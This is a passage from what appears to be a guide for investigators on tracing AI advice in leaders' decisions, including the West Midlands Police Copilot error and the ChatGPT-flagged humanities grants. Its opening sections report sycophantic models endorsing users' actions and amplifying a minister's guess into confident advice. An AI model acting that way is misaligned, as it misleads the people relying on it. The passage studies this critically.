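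Another form is approval of what the user has done or wants to do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the users described deceiving someone. In the experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly. These were private quarrels, so the effect may differ in size for a minister or chief executive with advisers in the room.

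A log may show a sycophantic model repeating a leader's own view in stronger terms. Suppose a minister writes that a depot seems lightly guarded and asks whether a strike would be sensible. The model replies that it would be, because the depot is lightly guarded. She asks for the best arguments, and it calls the strike "the only responsible option". She then reads this to her colleagues as the model's assessment. The model has treated her guess about the guards as fact, and her colleagues believe that she and the model reached the same view independently.

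The investigator can detect this by tracing each claim in the output back to where it first appeared in the conversation. In the example, the claim about the guards came from the minister, and the model added only confidence. If the answer led her to cancel a reconnaissance flight or led a colleague to drop an objection, it still changed how the decision came about and may have been one of its causes. If she had already signed the order and nothing changed afterwards, the answer pleased her but did not influence the decision.

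Kim's case doesn't fit this pattern neatly. ChatGPT's first known answer was unwelcome and matched what Park had told him. The later plan took his aim as given, but a human consultant asked for that plan might have done the same without thinking the request wise. The unwelcome answer may also have influenced Kim. After reporting it, he asked Park to contact the legal department and to call him, and his next known moves concerned pressure and control instead of cancellation.

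### Replay

An investigator can test whether the advice was typical of the model or a rare result by running a replay, which means giving the same model the same prompt many times and counting how often it gives the same advice. If only the prompt has survived, a replay can suggest what the answer probably contained, but it can't prove what the leader read.

A replay can also test for sycophancy. The investigator runs the original prompt, then a version without the leader's opinion, then one in which the user leans the other way. If the model recommends a strike to a user who favours one and patience to a user who doesn't, its recommendation mostly reflects the user's opinion. Before starting, the investigator should write down what counts as the same advice, and someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer should judge whether the answers match.

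Replays have several limits:

- **Random variation.** Answers differ from run to run, so one replay proves very little. If a plan appears in 70 of 100 runs, the true rate is probably between about 60% and 80%.
- **Retired versions.** The model may no longer be available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts in February 2026, a month before the Krafton ruling. A newer model may have learned about the case itself from the news, or may find it through a web search.
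- **Hidden instructions.** Companies give a chatbot instructions that the user doesn't see, and they can change them without notice. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. A replay a week later would have missed this.
- **Stored memory.** A new account lacks the memories, custom instructions and uploaded files that may have shaped the original answer, while the leader's own account may since have gained others.

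The investigator should ask the provider for the exact model version and the hidden instructions in force at the time, then replay the whole conversation, in its original language, up to the output in question. The opinion doesn't supply enough material to do this for Kim's chats. Anyone who tried would have to invent the prompts, and the result would depend on the wording they chose.

Suppose, in an invented case, that an inquiry wants to know where a minister's plan for a strike came from. Her prompt has survived, but the answer has not. The plan combines an unusual route with a strike at 04:00. It appears in 70 of 100 replays. The inquiry also gives the same documents to 20 human advisers, who don't use AI and don't know what the minister chose, and 2 of them propose the same plan. The likelihood ratio is:

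(70 ÷ 100) ÷ (2 ÷ 20) = 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7

If the inquiry considered the two sources equally likely beforehand, the probability that the plan came from the AI system rises to about 88%.

The small number of advisers makes this figure uncertain. With 2 out of 20, the true rate among human advisers could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%, which would put the ratio between about 2 and 25. The comparison also leaves out other sources, such as the minister's own experience or an old contingency plan. If the system rarely produced the plan in replays with a neutral prompt, the inquiry would have to consider whether the minister's question already contained much of it.

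Even a very high ratio would show only where the plan came from, not whether the minister would have struck without the chatbot. She may have decided to strike before she opened it, in which case she would otherwise have used the general's plan.

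## When the AI material reached the leader through staff

Krafton's chief executive typed his own prompts, so an investigator knew whose account to search. If an aide consults the AI system instead, the leader's account has no record of it, and the leader may not know that anyone used AI. The investigator then has to trace the leader's briefing paper back to the person who used the system.

The best-documented case concerns a football match in Birmingham, England. In October 2025, a safety group run by the city council followed the advice of West Midlands Police and barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. A police report defending the ban mentioned an earlier Maccabi match against West Ham United, which Microsoft's chatbot Copilot had made up.

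### How the police came to recommend a ban

A Safety Advisory Group advises a council on safety conditions for events at sports grounds. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the report of an inquiry by MPs, describes the police's input as the main driver of the ban, although the council was formally responsible for it. Within the police, a gold commander set the strategy, a silver commander planned the tactics and bronze commanders ran parts of the operation.

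The police first planned to admit the away supporters. They had reasons to worry, including a riot by Legia Warsaw fans in 2023 and intelligence that some local people were urging others to "arm themselves". On 1 October, a chief inspector held a video meeting with three Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, where there was serious disorder. The force then turned against admitting the fans. The MPs call the force's assessment of the events in Amsterdam the "tipping point".

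The police briefed the safety group on 7 October, and the next day the gold commander asked it to review whether away supporters should attend. On 9 October, the group's chair requested a clearer rationale. The gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter about Amsterdam, and on 16 October the group decided to give Maccabi no tickets. After the prime minister called this the wrong decision, the group met again on 24 October to reconsider, this time with a written report from the silver commander, and the ban stayed in place.

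The chief inspector of constabulary, Sir Andy Cooke, examined that report for the home secretary. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) lists eight inaccuracies. One was the statement that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that day. The other seven exaggerated the disorder in Amsterdam or the Maccabi fans' part in it. For example, the police report accused the fans of throwing members of the public into the river. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

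### The chief constable's evidence

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, admitted to the MPs on 1 December 2025 that the reference to the West Ham match was wrong and blamed "social media scraping", according to the UK Parliament transcript. When the MP Paul Kohler suggested that the police had done an AI search, Guildford replied, "No, not at all." He also said the error had "no material impact" on the document.

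He went further on 6 January 2026, telling the MPs "We do not use AI" and that an officer had "basically Googled" for previous matches, according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*. He had also told Cooke's inspectors that the force used no AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee told them that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination".

Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter of 12 January. In a second letter, he said he had learned of the Copilot search on 9 January (Guildford, 2026). The force's intelligence manager had used Copilot to find out when Maccabi last played in the UK, and a football officer had separately searched Google. Guildford's earlier account therefore described a real search, but not the one that produced the match.

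The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he testified. It still criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since others in the force knew by 6 January and MPs had asked him about AI five weeks earlier. His denial was wrong because he had relied on what his staff told him. An investigator who hears such a denial should ask the leader whom they questioned, and then question those people directly.

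### The path of the invented match

Guildford's second letter makes it possible to follow the match from the chatbot to the safety group.

| Date | Where the match appeared | Who could have checked it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2025 | Copilot's output | The intelligence manager |
| 5 September | An email | The silver commander |
| Not given | The silver commander's plan | The silver commander and the plan's readers |
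| 17 September | A briefing at the first gold meeting | The officers at the meeting |
| 23 October | The written report for the safety group | Its author, the senior officers who approved it and the group |

No public record shows that anyone in the table checked the match. Cooke found that some material in the written report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Checking a fixture list would have quickly exposed the error, as would calling London's Metropolitan Police, which would have had records of such a match. When Kohler asked why nobody had called, Guildford said he believed it was because the information was irrelevant.

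The match appeared in an email, a plan, a briefing and a report, but all four depended on one Copilot output. An investigator who found it in both the plan and the briefing could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

The false answer may also have kept better evidence out. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told the MPs that Maccabi's last match in England was at Chelsea, with 3,000 Maccabi fans, and that the one before was at Stoke. He said police reports on those matches would exist. If Copilot had named the Chelsea match, someone might have asked for the report on it. There is no evidence that this would have happened, but an investigator could ask the intelligence manager whether they stopped searching once they had an answer.

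### Did the AI material change the decision?

The invented match is very unlikely to have caused the original ban. The silver commander received the reference to it on 5 September and officers discussed it on 17 September, but the force changed its position only after the Dutch meeting on 1 October. According to Cooke, the errors first reached the safety group in the written report, not in the oral briefing of 16 October, so the group seems to have learned of the match only after imposing the ban. The sentence he quotes also doesn't allege any trouble at the match.

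Cooke adds that the inaccuracies "would of course have been in the gold and silver commanders' minds" when they made their recommendation. This is plausible for the West Ham match because it was in the silver commander's plan, but Cooke offers no evidence that either commander gave the match any weight.

Copilot's part in the claims about Amsterdam matters more than the invented match, which came too late to influence the group's first decision. The Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims came from a Copilot query. It also says that an AI search produced some of the questionable information in the gold commander's letter of 10 October. The group's chair received that letter six days before the ban, early enough for it to influence the decision.

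The committee does not say exactly which claims came from Copilot or when the police made the query. A query before 8 October could have helped persuade the commanders to oppose away fans. A query on 9 October, after the chair asked for a clearer rationale, would look more like an attempt to support a recommendation they had already made, but it could still have influenced undecided members of the group.

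The chief inspector took handwritten notes at the Dutch meeting, typed them up as an email on 9 October and did not keep them, so that record is lost too. Guildford told the MPs that the Dutch commanders had described people being thrown into the river, and the Dutch police later contradicted the force's account. Without the notes, an investigator can't tell whether the claim began as a misunderstanding of the Dutch commanders, a Copilot output or a mixture of the two. The Copilot log might help if its wording or mistakes match those in the email or the letter.

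Both inquiries found confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In Cooke's view, it affected how the police arrived at their recommendation and how strongly they presented it. The MPs agreed, and concluded that "evidence was selected partially in order to justify the ban". On this view, the police accepted the AI's errors because the errors suited a case they were already making. The MPs also could not rule out political pressure.

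Neither inquiry decided whether the police would have recommended the ban without Copilot. The MPs came closer to finding that it contributed. They said the police had judged the fans unusually dangerous by relying on inaccurate information, including false information from AI. On the published evidence, AI material likely contributed to the case the police put to the safety group, and there is a roughly even chance that it contributed to the police's own recommendation. Confidence in both judgements is low because the Copilot logs are not public.

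### What followed

The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said on 14 January 2026 that she had lost confidence in Guildford, and he retired two days later. The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement* quotes him as blaming a "political and media frenzy".

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates serious complaints against the police, began its own inquiry that month. On 26 August, it announced that it was investigating Guildford, along with a senior officer and a staff member, for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC stressed that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

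According to its announcement, the written report of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". But the safety group had imposed the ban eight days earlier, so the report could have underpinned only the decision to keep it. An investigator who confused the two decisions would greatly overstate the influence of the West Ham match.

### Following a claim back to its first appearance

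The IOPC set out to learn who had prepared the police report, how they obtained the information and what checks were in place, according to The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban*. An investigator can ask the same about any document that a leader relied on:

1. List every factual claim in the version that the leader saw, and treat each one separately.
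2. Search earlier drafts, emails, slides and meeting notes for the first appearance of each claim. Search for names and numbers as well as exact wording, because people paraphrase.
3. Ask the author of that first version where the claim came from, and obtain the log if the answer is an AI system.
4. At each later step, record who passed the claim on, who checked it and against what. Note where a source or a word such as "reportedly" disappeared.
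5. Establish whether the claim reached the leader before the decision, and whether the leader used it.

A leader can approve a decision without anyone having checked the evidence for it. The MP Valerie Vaz asked Mahmood who was the most senior officer to have reviewed all the evidence and signed off the decision. According to Vaz's *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, Mahmood answered that the final decision on the force's recommendation was the chief constable's. This answer identifies who was responsible, but not whether he or anyone else had checked the evidence.

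Tracing claims separately also prevents an investigator from blaming the AI system for every error in a document. The police report contained errors of several kinds:

| Claim in the report | Apparent origin | What the Dutch police or other records show |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | Copilot | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | The silver commander's "professional assumption", according to Guildford | The Dutch deployed 1,200, and say they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
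| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Possibly the addition of two separate groups, according to Lord Mann | Fans targeted some individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Fans threw members of the public into the river | Disputed, with Copilot and the Dutch meeting both possible | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal |

### A ship's cargo and two court rulings

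On 18 September 2026, CNN described a US intelligence report in which a chatbot's error had led to a Chinese ship's cargo being misidentified. Officials checked the report during preparations to intercept the ship and caught the error. Until then, the commanders may not have known that the report relied on a chatbot.

The timing could make the AI's influence easier to measure. If the commanders cancelled the operation as soon as they learned of the error, with no other news in between, the false cargo report was probably decisive in the preparations. If they carried on, they must have had other reasons. The investigator should obtain the orders from just before and just after the correction, as well as the analyst's log.

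In courts, the document that staff draft can become the decision itself. In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit that contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who had nothing to do with the case.

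Both judges explained what had happened in October letters responding to questions from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals wrote that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of his chambers. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from documents in the case file. Each said that his court had published a draft before the usual review. Wingate had previously described his errors as clerical, which left unclear whether AI had caused them.

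The letters show that staff used AI systems, but not that these influenced how the judges ruled. Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law, which suggests that the AI text affected his written reasons more than the result. This is weak evidence, because a judge who has already announced a result may be reluctant to reverse it. Wingate's instructions to the clerk would be better evidence. If he told the clerk which side had won before drafting began, Perplexity could hardly have caused that choice.

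### Marks that AI leaves in a text

When nobody admits to using AI, the document may still contain clues. Invented references are among the most useful, because language models can produce a convincing title, author and date for a work that doesn't exist. People also garble references, but they seldom invent a complete one by accident. An investigator should still find out where the invented reference first appeared, since an aide may have copied it from somebody else's paper.

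Codes left behind by a chatbot are stronger evidence. ChatGPT may add a tag with its name to the web addresses it supplies, and text copied from it sometimes includes fragments of its internal citation codes. In May 2025, a White House commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist, and The Washington Post found ChatGPT's citation codes in some of the references. The White House blamed formatting problems. The codes showed that someone had used ChatGPT to find or format references, but not that it had shaped the commission's conclusions.

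Wording typical of AI is much weaker evidence. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) found that words such as "delves" became far more common in research abstracts after ChatGPT appeared, and estimated that language models had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. This method works for millions of texts together, but it can't show whether AI wrote a particular memo, because some people always wrote that way and others have picked up the habit from reading AI text.

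### How reliable AI-text detectors are

Detectors are programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text. Some measure how predictable each word is, while others are trained on large collections of human and AI writing. They can mislabel human writing as AI (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative).

AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one free one on nearly 2,000 human passages and on AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium-length and long passages. The free detector wrongly flagged at least 30% of the human passages. People can also be good at detecting AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge 300 articles,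 and the majority verdict was wrong only once. Neither test included models released in 2026 or secret briefing papers, so an investigator should first try a detector on papers of known origin from the same office.

Even a low false positive rate matters when AI wrote few of the papers. Suppose an office produces 1,000 papers, of which AI wrote 100, and a detector catches 95 of those. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 900 human-written papers, or 9 papers, a flagged paper has a 91% chance of being AI-written. If it wrongly flags 10%, or 90 papers, the chance falls to 51%.

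An AI-text detector would probably have missed the AI material in the West Midlands report. Detectors look for patterns in the writing, and a police officer can describe an invented football match in their own words. The decisive evidence came from a member of the force who told the inspectors about Copilot.

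## What testimony can and cannot show

Witnesses can often supply facts that a log leaves out, such as who read an AI system's answer and whom they told. They are much less reliable about why they made a decision. A lawsuit over cancelled research grants illustrates both points, because lawyers questioned the officials under oath and could compare their testimony with the prompts.

### The humanities-grants case

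The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In early April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had drawn up the lists of grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that Trump had set up that January, and neither had experience of running a grant programme. Scholarly associations and authors sued in New York (*American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*).

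Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding work on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and NEH staff had already rated each grant by how closely it related to DEI. Fox then used ChatGPT to recheck grants that the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave it a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters, but did not define DEI. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. Its stated reason was that sharing cultural heritage promotes inclusion.

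The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more, along with the spreadsheet of prompts and answers. The plaintiffs' lawyers could therefore check Fox's testimony against these records when they questioned him in January 2026.

*Video-Recorded Deposition of Justin Fox* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2026) records how Fox's account changed as the questions became more specific. Asked how he got from a grant's description to the stated reason for flagging it, he said he had used the description. He then mentioned keyword "extractors" in Excel, then "closed-source aggregators", then a language model from OpenAI. Asked whether that was ChatGPT, he said it wasn't. The lawyer later showed him the spreadsheet, which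 had a column headed "GPT response", and Fox agreed that it contained commands for ChatGPT. He eventually accepted that it would be false to say he had not used ChatGPT in any capacity in his work on National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) grants.

This looks evasive, but Fox may partly have been distinguishing the ChatGPT app from other software that sends text to OpenAI's models. An investigator who asks only about "ChatGPT" may get a denial that is literally true even if someone used an OpenAI model through other software.

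Fox also testified that he had read every description and edited every explanation the model wrote. The documents show that in at least one case he kept the model's reasoning. ChatGPT linked a grant for a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust to DEI because the film dealt with "overlooked histories" and amplified "marginalized voices". The list that Fox sent to the NEH's leaders used the same two phrases, and neither comes from the grant's description. He may have edited other entries more heavily. When the lawyer asked him why the film counted as DEI, he also spoke of amplifying marginalised voices, but he had just heard the text read aloud, so his answer does not show what he thought in March 2025.

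The lawyer asked Fox why he had needed a language model if he had already read every grant. Fox said he could have filled in the column himself, and added, "So my answer is I don't know why." He called ChatGPT an "intermediary step" that did not decide anything. Judge McMahon (2026), in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, noted that neither Fox nor the government could identify a single grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's explanation. Her test is a good one for any claim of human review, because someone who has checked more than a thousand answers, some of them absurd, should remember overruling a few.

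### Who made the decision

Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, had formal authority over the grants. He testified that he had not known about ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to end. When lawyers showed him some of the explanations, he said they did not make sense. He also testified that he "was the final decider". But on 1 April 2025 he had emailed Fox, asking him to spare grants with no real link to DEI and conceding that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

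The two DOGE employees also contradicted each other. Fox said repeatedly that the decision belonged to McDonald and his colleague Adam Wolfson. Cavanaugh said that he and Fox had "both rejected" McDonald's recommendation. ACLS, one of the plaintiffs, dates Cavanaugh's deposition to five days before Fox's. Cavanaugh's answer deserves more weight because it hurt his own side. McMahon relied on it and the email in finding that DOGE had made the decisions. She ruled in May 2026 without a trial, because testimony cannot create a genuine dispute when the documents overwhelmingly contradict it.

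Documents written at the time can be wrong too. On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top". Cavanaugh testified that they had received no such pressure from the White House and that the message was a "time pressure tactic". A historian who had only the message might conclude that the White House had intervened.

### The "chosen instrument"

The US Constitution forbids the government from withdrawing a grant because it dislikes the recipient's viewpoint. The government's lawyers suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT the government's "chosen instrument", because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers as its own. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who submits invented citations and blames the chatbot.

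Her reasoning establishes who was responsible but not how much ChatGPT influenced the outcome, because officials are responsible for a tool they choose whether or not it changes what they do. SDNY Blog, a legal site, summarises her as finding that DOGE relied heavily on ChatGPT to generate reasons. That summary is accurate, but it is a narrower claim than saying that ChatGPT chose the grants.

ChatGPT's answers almost certainly contributed to the labels on the final lists, but they were probably not decisive for most cancellations. On 12 March, the day DOGE first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 grants from Joe Biden's presidency and wrote that the unspent money could "presumably be clawed back". Wolfson testified that DOGE later made clear it also wanted to end grants that did not fit the new government's priorities. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years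 survived. McMahon found that DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants solely because it had linked them to DEI. She did not have to decide whether DOGE would still have cancelled them if ChatGPT had answered no.

### Why sincere witnesses get their reasons wrong

Fox and McDonald had reasons to protect themselves, but honest witnesses also make mistakes about their own motives. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, yet shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. They talked about the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

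Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked why they did something often look for a plausible cause, as an outsider would. If they are right, a minister who says that she ordered a strike because of the intelligence may only be reporting what usually justifies a strike. Her answer could still be correct, but her confidence in it is little evidence that it is.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something.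 Some justified the choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this effect choice blindness.

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) later found the same effect with moral and political opinions, which matter more to most people than choosing a face. After 160 people rated statements on a questionnaire, the researchers secretly reversed two of the statements. When the participants read their answers back, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

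People also remember their earlier opinions poorly after changing their minds. In George Goethals and Richard Reckman's 1973 study, *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, high-school students discussed the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A well-prepared accomplice of the researchers argued against their view. The students moved towards the accomplice's position, then remembered their original answers as close to their new ones. A leader persuaded by a chatbot may likewise say in good faith that they had always held their new view.

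### Whether people notice AI influence

Recent experiments suggest that AI systems can influence people's views without their noticing. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people wrote about public issues with an AI assistant whose suggested sentence completions favoured one side. The writers' own views moved towards that side, and most did not notice the bias or its influence on them. Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, did not reduce the effect.

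People also seem to overlook bias in chatbots that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 participants discussed politics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. The agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain, yet participants regarded those chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A leader who says "I'd have noticed if it had been pushing me" may only be able to notice this when a chatbot disagrees with them.

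*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025) reports that people who worked with a biased AI system became more biased themselves, often without realising how much it had influenced them.

Most of these participants were volunteers with nothing at stake and no colleagues to argue with, so the size of the effect on a minister is unknown. The results are also averages. Some participants who denied any influence were right, but the experiments cannot show which ones.

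A denial is therefore weak evidence that the advice had no influence, while an admission is stronger evidence that it did. Suppose that 80% of leaders who were influenced by AI advice would sincerely deny it, as would 95% of leaders who were not. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or 0.84, which lowers a 50% probability of influence only to 46%. An admission has a ratio of 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, which raises the same probability to 80%. These figures are invented and leave out lying, which would make a denial even weaker evidence. An admission would also be weaker evidence if the leader had something to gain from blaming the AI system.

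### When people do know their reasons

Some psychologists think Nisbett and Wilson claimed too much. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, pointed out that participants in such experiments usually see only one version of the situation. Each shopper saw the stockings in one arrangement, so they could not discover what the researchers learned by comparing many people. Their failure to discover it does not show that people cannot report any of their reasons.

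*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) sets out when reports tend to be accurate. People can describe what they are paying attention to if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards and report their thoughts without trying to explain them. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris et al., 2025) found that people choosing between options with several features could report fairly well how much weight they had given to each feature. This kind of choice resembles a leader's decision more than the choice between stockings does, because the person knows the considerations and compares them deliberately.

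A remark from the day of the decision is more useful to an inquiry than a careful explanation a year later. Krafton's chief executive complained to a colleague about ChatGPT's answer soon after reading it. That message is better evidence that he took the answer seriously than his testimony at trial could be. For the same reason, it is usually better to ask a leader what they read next than why they made the decision.

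### Motives to deny, exaggerate and blame

People who use AI at work have reason to keep quiet about it. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll ran four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and others did judge AI users more harshly. A leader may also want to protect their authority, and an aide may want to hide that they broke a rule against entering official material into a chatbot. A denial can be honest but wrong, as the West Midlands chief constable's was.

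Other people exaggerate AI's role. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission penalised two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for false claims about how they used AI. The firms wanted to attract clients. An official who wants a larger technology budget or a supplier who wants another contract has a similar incentive. The same motives can affect anonymous sources, whom the investigator may be unable to question.

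After a decision has gone wrong, a witness who says "the system told us to" may be telling the truth, but also gains from being believed. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which people who delegated a task to a machine could avoid punishment for harm more easily than people who delegated it to another person. The investigator should therefore look for the same claim in messages sent before anyone complained.

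### The Vincennes: memory against machine data

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Several crew members told the Navy's inquiry that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

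The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, had recorded the radar data. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the aircraft had climbed continuously from take-off, inside its assigned airway. One crew member recalled it at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots. The system's data for about that time showed it at 12,000 feet, climbing at 380 knots. The crew had also reported a military identification code, but the recording showed the airliner transmitting a civilian one. The operator had probably picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

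Fogarty thought that stress and the early report of a military code had led the crew to unconsciously distort later information to fit the attack they expected, which he called "scenario fulfillment". He did not conclude that they had lied. The agreement between their accounts was weak evidence that they were accurate, because the crew shared a voice circuit and had heard the same mistaken reports.

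The recording also had limits, since it showed what data the system held but not which numbers each person had looked at. The large displays did not show altitude, so operators had to read it from a small screen and compare successive figures to see whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts have suggested that the crew called up the airliner's old track number, which the system had since reassigned to a descending US military aircraft. If so, someone may have accurately remembered a reading from another plane. A chatbot log likewise does not show what the leader took from the chatbot's answers.

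### An interview in four stages

The investigator should read the log before the interview, but the witness should not see it until they have given their own account. Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) tested this order in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*. Police trainees who had learned to withhold evidence until the suspect had given an account were right about whether the suspect was lying 85% of the time, compared with 56% for trainees without this training. Withholding the log also helps with honest witnesses, who may otherwise confuse what they read in it with what they remember. Fox had spent four hours with government lawyers the day before his deposition and had looked at emails and spreadsheets, so even his first answers were not a fresh recollection.

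The investigator first asks the leader for a free account of how the decision came about, from the first discussion to the order, without interrupting or mentioning AI. The investigator should ask about software only after that, in terms broad enough to cover any program that wrote, summarised, ranked or predicted something for the leader or for anyone who briefed them. If the leader says no, the investigator asks how they know. Fox said that his personal phone held nothing relevant and that he had not needed to search it, but he also said that he had used it to exchange Signal messages with Cavanaugh, and that the app had deleted them automatically.

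The investigator then asks what the leader thought before the consultation, how sure they were, and whom they told and when. People tend to remember their old views as similar to their present ones, so the useful part of the answer is the names and dates. The investigator uses these to look for a message or a colleague that can confirm the earlier view.

Next, the investigator shows the leader the exchanges from the log one at a time, in order, and asks what they read, what was new to them and what they did next. The investigator should also ask for an occasion when the leader rejected the system's advice. Because the leader is now explaining their reasons after seeing the text again, the notes should record which statements they made before seeing the log and which after.

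The investigator interviews colleagues separately, on the same day if possible, and asks each what the leader said before and after the consultation. Each should also say how they know, since several people may be repeating one remark. Independent accounts are harder to get once testimony is public. Law360's *American Council of Learned Societies et al v. McDonald et al* reports that in March 2026 a judge allowed the plaintiffs in the humanities case to repost videos of the depositions online. Any later witness could then watch the earlier testimony.

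| Answer | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked the chatbot", with details that match a log the witness has not seen | The leader consulted it or heard about the exchange from someone who did | Whether the answer mattered |
| "I never used AI" | Little, unless the witness explains how they know and a search supports it | Whether staff used it |
| "I read the answer and rejected it", with a note from the time | The leader considered the advice | Whether it affected their confidence or the timing |
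| "I had already decided", with a dated message from before the consultation | The advice did not produce the original choice | Whether the leader would otherwise have changed course |
| "It changed my mind", with a record of the earlier view | The advice probably contributed | Whether something else would have changed it anyway |
| "The system made the decision" | The witness wants the inquiry to see it that way, and may have delegated the choice | Who is responsible, and whether anyone checked the output |
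| A colleague's "She was against it at noon and for it at two" | Roughly when the leader's view changed | What changed it |

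## Automation bias and what experiments say about reliance on advice

Leaders often can't tell whether AI advice influenced them, so an investigator may want to know how other people respond to it. In an experiment, researchers can record what someone thinks beforehand, control the advice they receive and measure what changes. Presidents don't take part in such studies, so most of the participants are doctors, cadets or members of the public.

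### Two errors and their opposite

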